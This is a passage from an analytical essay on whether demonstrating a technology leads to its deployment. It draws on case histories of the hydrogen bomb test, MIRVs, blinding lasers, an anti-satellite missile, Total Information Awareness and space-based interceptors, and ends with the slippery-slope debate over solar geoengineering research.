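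A much shorter delay also proved too difficult. The AEC had scheduled Mike for three days before the presidential election, and Truman would have welcomed a technical reason to postpone it until afterwards. Galison and Bernstein report that the AEC's advisers considered a brief postponement too wasteful. Mike went ahead on 1 November 1952.

Officials had planned Mike as a test of feasibility, not of a weapon. The device was the size of a house, and they expected to need another year and a half before they could add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile. But they did not pause to consider whether to do so. Immediately after the test, according to Meade, the Defense Department issued a formal requirement for a deliverable hydrogen bomb by 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission's *The Thermonuclear Weapon Test Program* (1952) shows that the commissioners were due to discuss before Christmas when to hold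 the next series of tests. In March 1954 that series produced Bravo, a bomb that an aircraft could carry, with over a thousand times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Bravo's fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them, and people around the world protested. For a few weeks President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, seriously considered proposing that both sides stop testing. Eisenhower complained that otherwise the world would go on thinking of Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

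By late May Dulles had doubts. Merchant (1954), a State Department official, listed them in a memo: a halt might handicap the United States in missiles, dampen its scientists' initiative by limiting their experiments, and backfire as propaganda. The AEC, the Pentagon and the military chiefs also opposed a halt, and in June Eisenhower gave way. Each success had made the next test more valuable to the people who wanted it. In 1949 a ban would have meant giving up a weapon that might never work, but by 1954 the weapon worked and a ban would have prevented improvements to it.

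### What a delay might have achieved

Bundy argues that a test ban could keep hydrogen bombs out of the world only if it came into force before the first one exploded. He does not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban, or that it would have lasted. The little available evidence gives no sign that Soviet leaders hesitated over the hydrogen bomb, and they may have decided to build one before Truman did. Bundy criticizes the American government because nobody in it tried to find out whether the Soviets would agree to a ban.

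Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American nuclear weapons laboratories, compared the actual American and Soviet tests and concluded that the United States could have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb with little risk. Even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, York thought they would have had time to develop their own bomb on much the same schedule as the Soviets. They would also have kept a far larger stock of atomic bombs in the meantime.

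If York is right, much of Nitze's worry about cheating disappears, because the United States could have answered a Soviet test in time. Bundy finds York persuasive on the technology but not on the politics. A president who had held back alone and then watched the Soviets succeed would have suffered badly. A Soviet breach of an agreement would presumably have done less political damage, since the president could have blamed the Soviet Union.

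York's comparison relies on knowledge that nobody had in 1952. It also assumes that American scientists would have found the new design when they needed it, but those scientists disagreed about how likely that was. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the discovery "came about by a series of accidents", and that earlier calculations would have led nearly anyone else to give up. Teller presented the discovery as a natural result of earlier work. Galison and Bernstein point out that each man had a motive for his account. Bethe was defending the laboratory, and later Oppenheimer, against charges of delay, while Teller thought the laboratory could have succeeded years earlier if it had tried harder.

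Bethe's account strengthens the case for the panel's proposal. If the sensible conclusion in 1950 was that the bomb would not work, then news that it had worked was valuable to Soviet physicists. They tested a partly thermonuclear bomb nine months after Mike and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. But they were already working on the problem and probably lacked the equipment to learn much from Mike's debris, so the test may have given them more encouragement than technical information.

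Postponing the Mike test in 1952 would probably not have prevented the hydrogen bomb. It might have delayed the bomb by some years, or shown with little loss that the Soviets would refuse an agreement. These gains were modest, but neither was possible after the test.

### More warheads on each missile

A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. Above the atmosphere, a small steerable stage lines itself up, releases one warhead, then adjusts its course for the next.

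In *The Origin of MIRV*, the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg dates the main American decisions to 1964. That autumn, officials decided to develop MIRVs for the Air Force's Minuteman missile and for a new submarine-launched Navy missile, later called Poseidon. Flight tests began in August 1968. The Air Force deployed its version in 1970 and the Navy in 1971.

John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress in 1968 that the idea for MIRVs came from planning in 1961 and 1962, when the Air Force found that it had more targets than Minuteman missiles. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, told senators the next year that work on MIRVs had received money before the United States knew about Galosh, the missile defense system that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. Most people believed instead that MIRVs were an answer to Soviet missile defenses, which a larger number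 of incoming warheads could overwhelm.

The physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime government adviser, later explained that Robert McNamara, secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, wanted MIRVs in case the Soviets built defenses, while the military wanted to destroy more targets. Leitenberg adds that the Joint Chiefs of Staff were demanding many more missiles, and MIRVs let McNamara cover more targets without buying them. The chiefs had at first preferred a single, larger warhead. Civilian officials in McNamara's office reportedly had to teach them the advantages of several small ones, so the office helped create the military's demand for MIRVs.

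Those advantages were large. In 1967 Nitze, by then at the Pentagon, compared ten 50-kiloton warheads with one 10-megaton warhead. The ten had only a twentieth of the total explosive power, but they could destroy ten times as many airfields and other unprotected targets, and 1.2 to 1.7 times as many missile silos.

Silos made MIRVs dangerous as well as efficient. In one calculation Leitenberg cites, if accuracy improved to about an eighth of a mile, one 50-kiloton warhead would have a 62 percent chance of destroying a moderately hardened silo. Three would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.38³).

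Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, all in silos like that. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would have to fire its entire force to destroy about 620 of the other side's missiles. With three warheads per missile, it could destroy as many by firing 334 missiles and keep the other 666. A real attack would go less smoothly, partly because warheads that arrive close together can destroy one another. But whoever fired first would still have the advantage, and both governments would know this in a crisis.

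### After the missile-defense treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that allowed each only a very small missile defense. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. The treaty greatly weakened the case for MIRVs if their main purpose was to get through Soviet defenses. The Air Force still kept installing them until 550 of its 1,000 Minuteman missiles carried multiple warheads, and the Navy continued with Poseidon.

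Garwin said of multiple warheads in 1983, "We did not really consider giving them up." In his account, the Americans argued that the Soviets would not accept a ban "when we had tested and they hadn't". Leitenberg says that the Nixon administration never even considered not deploying them.

The argument about unequal tests had merit, because a ban on further tests would have left the United States with a proven weapon and the Soviet Union without one. The two sides' 1970 proposals illustrate the problem, since each side sought to protect what it had or wanted. The Americans offered to ban both testing and deployment, but with inspections that the Soviets were sure to refuse. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let them catch up.

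But the tests may have been more of an excuse than an obstacle. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, finds most of the usual explanations weak. Nixon's advisory committee on arms control had told him that the United States could monitor a ban on flight tests without inspectors. Domestic politics mattered, but Nixon defied conservatives over China and nationwide missile defense. Officials called MIRVs a bargaining chip but did not trade them for anything. Krepon concludes that both governments wanted freedom of action, the United States because it feared the growing Soviet missile force and wanted to be able to strike military targets.

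Laird's explanations for MIRVs shifted with the circumstances. In 1969 he told senators that they had nothing to do with Galosh. In a 1985 essay he called them a "needed hedge" against Soviet missile defenses and a cheap way to modernize when Congress was hostile to defense spending. Both statements can be true, since a weapon can acquire new purposes after the first decision to develop it. This is also why MIRVs continued after the treaty on missile defenses removed one of their purposes. The Soviets were adding 200 to 300 missiles a year during the talks, and the treaty did not limit those.

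In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations for Nixon, told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". Krepon doubts that this was candid, because everyone involved had foreseen more warheads and more vulnerable silos. William Hyland, a close aide to Kissinger, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs "the key decision" of the negotiations and said it had damaged American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced both a ban and strict limits on defenses through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

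A serious attempt at a ban would have had its best chance before August 1968, while neither side had yet flight-tested a MIRV. Even then, American officials who wanted to cover more targets would have resisted. The flight tests gave those officials a respectable argument and made a fair agreement harder to design, since equality now required the United States to dismantle a working system.

### York and Leitenberg on whether MIRV could be stopped

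York, who had also been the Pentagon's first director of defense research and engineering, thought that MIRV was close to inevitable. In a 1973 report for a Swedish peace research institute, he traced it to several separate lines of work. One was Transtage, an upper stage for the Titan III rocket that could put several satellites into different orbits in a single launch. People and ideas moved among these projects. If officials had stopped one project, York argued, the technology would have come from another. He also thought that more than one of the several arguments for deployment would have been enough on its own. He concluded that removing a few of these projects or arguments would have left the result "about the same".

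Leitenberg treats this explanation as a textbook case of the technological imperative, and rejects it. He relies on detailed studies by Ted Greenwood, Ronald Tammen and Harvey Sapolsky, which York's report did not cite. By 1964 officials had asked, independently of Transtage, for a weapon that could hit more targets. The satellite work may have helped convince people that MIRVs were feasible, but Leitenberg argues that it gave nobody a reason to want them.

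Leitenberg also objects that York treated development and deployment as a single step, as if governments never decided anything in between. The United States, for example, took sixteen years to decide whether to buy a new bomber, long after engineers had developed one. Leitenberg adds that the Soviet Union demonstrated something like Transtage's ability in its early Venus probes but did not then develop MIRVs. The Soviet example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a MIRV also needs small warheads and accurate guidance, and the Soviets may have been short of both.

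Morgan (2000), in *Factors promoting weapons research in cold war America*, sides with York after interviewing him. She agrees with Leitenberg that Soviet defenses did not give rise to MIRV, but attributes it to scientists' "insatiable drive to innovate", supported by Cold War budgets. Greenwood had written that MIRV was "not the inevitable result of the inexorable march of new technology". Morgan replies that he treats one invention as a separate event when it was part of a long process. She also points out that Greenwood himself found five groups that had invented MIRV at about the same time.

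With five inventors, stopping any one of them would probably have achieved little. This supports York's claim about invention fairly well, at least for orders aimed at particular projects. A ban on flight tests might still have worked, because neither government was likely to rely for its safety on a system it had never flown, however many groups had thought of it.

York's claim about deployment does not hold up as a claim about technology, because officials chose MIRVs for reasons they could state and decided how many to buy. Yet Leitenberg's evidence supports York on another point. The outcome was hard to change because many people wanted MIRVs for different reasons. If several arguments were each sufficient, MIRVs should have survived the loss of one of them, and in 1972 they did.

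None of this supports the neutrality claim. Leitenberg allows that the development decisions might already contain a strong intention to deploy, and says that this would make politics more decisive, not less. In that case, though, the officials who approved development in 1964 had already largely settled whether to deploy, and the tests confirmed their choice. Few people could have objected at the time. Sapolsky, whom Leitenberg quotes, says that only a few of those working on the Navy's missile knew that officials had added destroying hardened military targets to its purpose.

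The technological imperative may better explain the choices of some other countries. *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason 2016) also covers the newer nuclear powers. In it, Rajesh Basrur and Jaganath Sankaran expected India to field MIRVs largely because of technological momentum and its leaders' deference to weapons scientists. China had only recently put multiple warheads on a missile, and Jeffrey Lewis thought it did so more to show technical mastery than to attack silos. But China did this some four decades after the United States, which weakens the case for a technological imperative there.

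### How much each side reacted to the other

The idea that tests close off agreements draws on the common view that each side's moves in the arms race provoke the other's. The dates fit that view reasonably well.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First test with a thermonuclear reaction | May 1951 | August 1953 |
| First true hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry | March 1954 | November 1955 |
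| MIRVs on land-based missiles | 1970 | 1974 or 1975 |
| MIRVs on submarine missiles | 1971 | 1978 |

These dates don't show whether the Soviet Union was reacting to American tests or was already pursuing the same weapons more slowly. The Soviet hydrogen bomb project was under way before the Mike test. Leitenberg reproduces figures showing that work on two Soviet missiles that later carried MIRVs began in the mid-1960s, before any American flight test of MIRVs, though the designers may have added the multiple warheads later. He also thinks that some Soviet work on accuracy must have started long before the first Soviet MIRVs entered service, which suggests that the Soviet military wanted to destroy American silos for its own reasons.

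The 1972 treaty offers a rough test of one version of the theory. McNamara and many arms controllers had expected limits on defenses to slow the building of missiles, because they thought offense and defense drove each other. The treaty limited defenses, but the number of warheads kept climbing. Krepon takes this as evidence that the rivalry and the wish to strike military targets mattered more than each side's reactions to the other's moves.

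Other scholars give reaction a larger role. In Krepon and colleagues' volume, Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argue that the American lead in MIRVs, together with American interest in striking Soviet forces, pushed the Soviet Union to follow. Soviet missiles were bigger, so each could eventually carry more warheads. Arbatov and Dvorkin believe that a limit in the late 1960s or early 1970s would have made the rivalry far less intense. Brendan Green and Austin Long describe American leaders who looked at the overall balance and feared that restraint would alarm allies and invite coercion. Such leaders will keep building whether or not the other side has just tested something.

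If the skeptics are right, a test provokes less than the 1952 panel feared, because a determined rival is already working on the weapon. Even without provoking a rival, a test can make agreement less likely by giving one side a lead. The United States had MIRVs to itself for only about five years, and then had to worry that its own silos were vulnerable.

Agreement was also still possible after tests, as it later was with anti-satellite weapons, but on narrower terms. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but continued testing underground. The United States and the Soviet Union did not begin to reverse the MIRV buildup until the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. By then they had been adding warheads for two decades, and their arsenals had passed 10,000.

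## Demonstrated systems that were not deployed, and some that returned

MIRVs survived the loss of one justification because several groups wanted them for different reasons. Determined opponents defeated four other American programs. These programs are better evidence than GAO's counts that a government can refuse a new capability, because in each case someone with the power to stop the program did so. They cannot show how often governments refuse, because all four are cases of refusal.

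| System | What it had done by the end | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle-mounted blinding laser | Worked as a prototype, but weighed too much to be practical | The Pentagon's civilian leaders, 1995 |
| Air-launched anti-satellite missile | Destroyed one satellite | Congress limited the tests in 1985, and the Pentagon canceled the missile in 1988 |
| Total Information Awareness | Some tools were on trial, but no complete system existed | Congress, 2003 |
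| Brilliant Pebbles | Never intercepted a missile | Congress cut it, and the Clinton administration ended it in 1993 |

Only the laser and the anti-satellite missile had worked, so only those two are refusals of a demonstrated capability.

### Blinding lasers

The Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS) was a laser that American soldiers could clip onto an M-16 rifle. The military described it and nine similar projects as ways to disrupt enemy optics such as binoculars and gunsights. Human Rights Watch (1995), the first group to identify all ten projects publicly, concluded that all of them could apparently also blind people. The group had obtained a 1994 Army legal review under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, the review showed that the LCMS's mission included burning out retinas from up to 3,000 feet.

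Inter Press Service reported that five of the ten projects already existed as prototypes, and the Army hoped to get approval for LCMS production in June 1995. The United States had sent three experimental lasers to Somalia that January. Advocates could also point to a rival, the Chinese company Norinco, which was exhibiting a "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines and advertising that it could injure people's eyesight.

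According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons*, the United States approved a contract for fifty LCMS prototypes on 31 August. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the services from developing lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. About a month later the Pentagon canceled the LCMS, on which the Army had spent $23 million and planned to spend $17 million more. On 13 October a conference in Vienna adopted an international protocol against such weapons.

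The Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said the weapon was cancelled because it had little real value and its backpack was too heavy for a soldier to carry anything else, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. John Gresham, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, blamed public stigma instead. Gresham's explanation fits the dates better, because the Army presumably knew how heavy the backpack was when it ordered fifty more. Still, the weight must have made the laser easier to give up.

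The protocol also required the major powers to give up little. Under the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), countries may not use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently. They may still make such lasers, and the ban does not cover blinding as a side effect of a laser's legitimate military use. Stop Killer Robots (2014), a campaign against autonomous weapons, explains in a memo that some governments feared losing other lasers, and the United States pointed out that it used lasers to guide weapons. Sweden and others then agreed to limit the ban to weapons meant for use against people, which allowed many of the major military powers to accept it.

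When the protocol took effect in July 1998, Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that the Pentagon had canceled several programs but appeared to be modifying others, including the LCMS, into dazzlers, which are supposed to blind people only temporarily. If the modified lasers did no lasting damage, this was what the protocol's supporters wanted, but Human Rights Watch suspected that the lasers' ability to blind people permanently had only become less obvious.

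### The anti-satellite missile

On 13 September 1985, an F-15 fighter fired an ASM-135 missile at an American satellite 345 miles above the Earth. The missile carried no explosive and destroyed the one-ton satellite by hitting it at about 15,000 miles per hour, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Vought ASM-135A Anti-Satellite Missile*. The satellite was still useful. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can* quotes a Navy spokesman as saying it had been "doing several experiments".

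The Air Force planned to buy 112 of the missiles and modify 20 fighters to carry them. But that December, Congress banned further shots at objects in space. Its members doubted that the United States needed the weapon and worried that it would encourage a Soviet program and hinder arms control. Democrats also pointed out that the Soviets had refrained from testing their own anti-satellite weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*. The 1952 panel that wanted to postpone the hydrogen bomb test had similar concerns, but it could only advise, whereas Congress controlled the money.

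Congress still allowed the Air Force to test the missile against points in the sky, which it did in 1986. The Air Force could learn something about the sensor from these flights, but not how reliably the missile hit satellites. By the end of the program, contractors had built 15 missiles and the Air Force had flight-tested five, according to The Aviationist's *Celestial Eagle Flight* (2025).

The Reagan administration, which had fought for the missile, canceled it in 1988. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the decision to arms control politics, cost overruns, and technical problems. White Eagle Aerospace's *Historic ASAT Test* adds that the Air Force's support was lukewarm. The Air Cache, an aviation website, says the cost grew from $500 million to $5.3 billion. The test ban probably made these problems worse, since engineers had fewer chances to fix the missile and the Air Force had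 less evidence to defend it.

The United States then had no dedicated anti-satellite missile, but it later regained the ability to destroy satellites. In February 2008 a Navy cruiser shot down a failing American spy satellite with a modified SM-3, a missile designed to intercept ballistic missiles. An interceptor that can find and strike a warhead above the atmosphere can, with some changes, strike a satellite in low orbit. Congress had stopped the ASM-135 but kept funding missile defense, which restored the capability. The 1985 demonstration probably had little to do with its return, because the Navy would have wanted a missile interceptor anyway.

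In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. Such tests leave debris that can hit other spacecraft for years. The pledge was easier to make than a similar one would have been in 1985, because by 2022 the United States had shown twice that it could destroy a satellite. The pledge does not restrict the missiles themselves or other ways of reaching a satellite. Dinner (2026), in *1 private spacecraft intercepts another on Space Force's groundbreaking 'Victus Haze' mission*, describes the Space Force's first "tactical intercept" in orbit, in which one spacecraft approached another without striking it. Dinner suggests that physical contact could be the next step.

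### Total Information Awareness

DARPA started Total Information Awareness (TIA) after the September 2001 attacks to search government databases and personal records for signs of terrorist plots. John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, ran it. DARPA expected to need three to five years to combine its tools into a prototype, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* (March 2003). Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, described the usual division of labor, in which intelligence and law enforcement agencies would take over the tools if they worked.

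Some of those agencies were already involved. National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006), by the reporter Shane Harris, describes a network of intelligence agencies that were experimenting with TIA's tools in 2003, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. During the invasion of Afghanistan, the military had also used tools from the DARPA project that preceded TIA's Genoa II.

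Many people feared that the government would use TIA to spy on innocent Americans. Poindexter's central role in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s made the program harder to defend, and he resigned in August 2003. The next month Congress agreed to end the program. The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), printed in the Congressional Record, prohibited spending on TIA, its components and any successor, at DARPA or elsewhere in the government. It also closed Poindexter's office and let DARPA keep only four of the office's projects: one on early signs of biological attack, two on war games, and one on processing foreign speech and text.

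But Congress made an exception for "Processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for counterterrorism, which it described in a classified annex. Agencies could use these tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. Congress therefore knew that some of the work would continue, but the public could not tell which parts.

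Harris used documents and intelligence sources to trace two of the most important. Both went to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research office at NSA headquarters.

| TIA project | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The prototype system that tied the other tools together | ARDA paid for it under the name "Basketball" until at least September 2004 |
| Genoa II, which was meant to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks | ARDA continued it as "Topsail", which was losing its funding by February 2006 |

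The evidence for the transfers is strong. An executive at the company building the prototype told subcontractors in an email that "a new sponsor has come forward" who would let them continue much of their work. A later Pentagon document described Basketball in exactly the same words as the original TIA contract. KDnuggets' *Controversial Government Data Mining Research Lives On* (2004), a summary of an Associated Press story, suggests that some of TIA's software for finding links between people and events also survived, though this is less certain.

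According to *Privacy Safeguards Quietly Killed*, an Associated Press report, TIA researchers had been working on ways to hide people's identities from agents until the agents found concrete evidence of terrorism. This privacy work ended, while some of the data-mining research moved to the intelligence agencies. When TIA's opponents stopped the public program, they also stopped work on the safeguards that its critics had encouraged people to demand.

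National Journal's verdict that TIA was "stopped in name only" is fair for Basketball but too strong for the whole program. Topsail was being canceled when the article was written, and the law restricted what agencies could do with the tools. It was hard to check whether the agencies obeyed. When Senator Ron Wyden, who had helped lead the effort to close TIA, asked at a 2006 hearing whether its projects had moved, the directors of national intelligence and the FBI said they did not know. The former head of the NSA offered to answer in a closed session.

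*NSA's Domestic Spying Grows As Agency Sweeps Up Data* (Gorman, March 2008) described a large NSA system for collecting and searching records of Americans' emails, internet searches, bank transfers, travel and telephone calls. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in the article, judged the system "essentially the same as Total Information Awareness".

The evidence does not show that DARPA's research made this surveillance unavoidable. Harris found no document showing that the NSA had used TIA's tools for domestic eavesdropping. Sniffen (2004) reported in *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* that ARDA had begun similar research in autumn 2002 and that Congress left that $64 million program alone. Secrecy News (2003) noted that a comparable ARDA program had a minimal public profile and no polarizing figure like Poindexter for opponents to rally against. Closing one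 program could not settle whether the government would search large collections of data, because the NSA wanted to do so and had other ways to learn how.

### Brilliant Pebbles and Golden Dome

The idea of shooting down missiles from orbit is almost as old as DARPA. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom 2004) quotes a 1960 paper from the agency's missile defense project that describes both the appeal and the difficulty. A missile is easiest to find and destroy while its engines are burning, and a hit at that stage eliminates all its warheads at once. But an interceptor has to be nearby at the time, and because satellites keep moving around the Earth, a country would need thousands of interceptors in orbit to have a few in the right place.

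In the 1980s President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative planned to put its interceptors in large orbiting "garages". These were expensive, and the Soviet Union could have destroyed a whole garage with one anti-satellite weapon. Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed many small interceptors instead, each able to find a missile and steer into it without outside help. Wood called them Brilliant Pebbles. He thought that about 7,000 would be enough and that mass production could cut the price of each to $100,000, or $700 million in total, excluding launch costs.

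The flight tests revealed little about whether this would work. In the first, in August 1990, a faulty bolt kept the rocket from shedding its protective shroud properly. In the third, in October 1992, the rocket began to break up 17 seconds after liftoff and controllers destroyed it. Both tests failed before the interceptor could do its job. The program estimated its own effectiveness from simulations of forty attacks, and GAO warned in 1992 that these relied on many unproven assumptions.

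Opponents of Brilliant Pebbles could cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which prohibited space-based interceptors. In 1991 Congress told the Pentagon to prepare a treaty-compliant defense with ground-based interceptors. It excluded Brilliant Pebbles from the initial plan but called for "robust funding" of research on them.

Congress had tried to separate research from deployment, but the attempt soon failed. At a hearing in April 1992, Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, accused Henry Cooper, head of the missile defense program, of favoring Brilliant Pebbles at the expense of the ground-based system. Cooper replied that he had followed the funding shares Congress had voted for. That August, Senator Carl Levin argued that if Congress did not want deployment to be a priority, "we should stop allocating such high sums for research on Brilliant Pebbles".

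Here someone with a vote on the budget came close to rejecting the neutrality claim. Congress cut funding for space-based interceptors from $465 million to $300 million. The Pentagon turned the program into a technology demonstration and handed it to the Air Force. Les Aspin, whom Time had earlier listed among the opponents in Congress, became secretary of defense in 1993 and cut the program again. That December an official ordered all work to stop, explaining that the budget could support only one program for intercepting missiles above the atmosphere. The collapse of the Soviet Union had also made an expensive space defense harder to justify.

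In January 1994, less than two months after the stop-work order, the Pentagon and NASA launched Clementine, a lunar probe with cameras and sensors developed for Brilliant Pebbles. It took almost 1.8 million images of the Moon and operated without human control for a full orbit, which tested another feature of the interceptors. A computer fault then used up its fuel before it could fly past an asteroid. Cooper later claimed that Clementine had proved nearly all the first-generation Brilliant Pebbles hardware and software in space, but the mission had not shown that an interceptor could hit an accelerating missile.

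Cooper recalled planning the probe right after a 1992 Senate debate convinced him that Congress would never allow Brilliant Pebbles tests in orbit. Baucom dates the planning several months earlier, to January. In both accounts, people in the program expected to lose the weapon and looked for a way to fly its technology.

In 2001 Livermore proposed a new generation of miniature interceptors, and in 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal removed the main legal obstacle to deploying them, but no constellation followed for more than twenty years, because no president was willing to pay for one.

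President Trump ordered a new national missile defense, later named Golden Dome, in January 2025. That July, Congress provided $5.6 billion for the system's space-based interceptors. By August 2026, 12 contractors had passed the first of four milestones, which involved ground tests of components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that passes the second milestone, and an extra $40 million to the first team to pass it. It expects to spend $3.2 billion on prizes before it decides whether a full constellation is feasible and awards larger production contracts.

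Formally, this leaves the decision to deploy until after the demonstration, but the program already has a 2035 target date and suppliers with a stake in it. One supplier, Voyager Technologies, said its sales from space-based interceptor work already matched those from a major ground-based interceptor (Aviation Week's *Voyager Reports Space-Based Interceptor Sales Matching NGI*).

Golden Dome could still fail for some of the same reasons as Brilliant Pebbles. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully carried out Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, estimates $185 billion over ten years and argues that outside estimates misunderstand his plans. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed about $9.8 billion for the next year, against a request of $17.5 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing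 Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). They said they supported the program and objected mainly to the Pentagon's reliance on one-time money outside the regular budget. A former official warned that the cost, partisan disputes and Trump's personal association with the project could end it after he leaves office (Waterman, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, 2026).

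Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) traces a "straight line" from Brilliant Pebbles to Golden Dome. The two are obviously similar, but similarity after three decades is weak evidence that the earlier research caused the later program. The idea predates Wood's project, which never produced a successful interception that could have persuaded anyone. Golden Dome does show that the 1993 cancellation held only as long as later governments agreed with it.

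### Why the refusals succeeded, and how long they lasted

Opponents could block a system more easily when its future user did not much want it. The Air Force was lukewarm about its anti-satellite missile, and the Army's laser was barely usable. Senators could reject Brilliant Pebbles and still support missile defense because Nunn offered a ground-based alternative. The intelligence agencies, however, wanted TIA's tools and kept some of them.

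Cancellation was also easier because little had been built. Canceling 15 missiles does not require disbanding squadrons or rewriting a war plan. An anti-satellite missile with ten years in service would have been harder to give up, even if the case against it was just as good.

These refusals were narrow, which made them easier to win and to get around. The United States might well have rejected a laser ban that threatened its guided weapons, and few members of Congress would have voted in 2003 to stop all research on finding terrorists in data. A broader refusal could have prevented more, but it would have needed the consent of people with good reasons to want the related technology.

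How long a refusal lasted depended partly on its legal form. Congress had to renew its limits on anti-satellite tests in each budget. A treaty is harder to undo, but the ABM Treaty let either side leave with six months' notice, and the United States eventually did. The laser protocol has been in force since 1998, probably in part because governments gave up so little to join it that few have much to gain by leaving.

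The anti-satellite missile is the best case for the neutrality claim. It had passed a spectacular test and the administration wanted to continue, but Congress held it back until the Pentagon gave up. However, opponents had to win votes in Congress after the test, and rising costs and an unenthusiastic Air Force helped them. Without that help, the successful test might have been enough to get the missile deployed. Opponents of several outdoor climate experiments have avoided having to argue against a successful test by stopping the experiments beforehand.

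## Solar geoengineering: does research lead to deployment?

The climate experiments that opponents stopped were part of research on solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. In the most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), aircraft or balloons would release reflective particles high in the atmosphere, imitating the cooling that followed the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991. O'Loughlin and Visioni report in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* that scientists broadly agree SAI is technically feasible. The particles gradually settle out, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. Climate models consistently project that SAI would lower the average global temperature, but their projections for regional rainfall and the ozone layer differ widely. Another method, marine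 cloud brightening, would spray seawater into low clouds to make them more reflective.

Weapons researchers usually have a military customer who will decide whether to field the result, so they can leave the argument about deployment to that customer. Solar geoengineering has no equivalent decision-maker, and one country's decision could change the weather in all the others. People in this field have therefore argued about whether research leads to deployment since before there was much research. The philosopher Dale Jamieson took up the ethics of deliberate climate change when there was little published work to cite, and feared that somebody might act before a proper literature existed (Jamieson 1996). More recently, hundreds of researchers signed a Non-Use Agreement that called for an end to public funding of the research itself, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out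 Party in Iceland* (2026).

### The slippery slope argument

Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, sets out the case against research in roughly this form:

1. Research into SAI will lead to its deployment.
2. There are decisive moral reasons against deploying it.
3. So nobody should research it.

"Decisive" means that the reasons against deployment outweigh every reason in favor. Some people make a weaker version of the argument, in which the reasons against deployment are serious but not necessarily decisive. Callies agrees that there are serious reasons, such as harmful side effects and the arrogance of trying to manage the climate. But the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because there may be serious reasons for deployment too.

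Callies doubts that research must lead to deployment. In the drug industry, only about one compound in nine gets from research to development. South Africa spent a couple of decades on research, built a working nuclear bomb, and then dismantled it.

These examples, and GAO's counts of Pentagon technologies that nobody adopted, show that research does not always lead to deployment. The examples are less reassuring about geoengineering. Companies drop some drugs because a regulator may refuse them, but Callies himself points out that no regulator oversaw geoengineering research. South Africa is also the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up, so the wider nuclear record supports the worry about a slippery slope.

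On the moral premise, Callies thinks there are decisive reasons not to deploy SAI now, since its effects are poorly understood and the harms of climate change have only begun. But nobody knows yet whether there will be decisive reasons against it in every future situation, and finding out would probably take more research. This is a problem for opponents of research, because they are arguing against the work that could show whether one of their premises is true.

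### Momentum and lock-in

Jamieson's 1996 paper concluded that nobody had met the conditions for deploying geoengineering, but that research should continue if it met conditions of its own. *The Ethics of Geoengineering*, a teaching outline of the paper, lists as the most serious worry that research often "leads unreflectively to development". It attributes this to a cultural attitude that if something can be done, it should be done.

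Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, lists other sources of momentum described in the literature. Scientists want their projects to continue, and people like to justify money already spent. A program creates institutions whose mission is to promote it, and even safe, basic research creates a scientific lobby for deployment. DARPA's hypersonic programs had most of these, and the Air Force also wanted the weapons.

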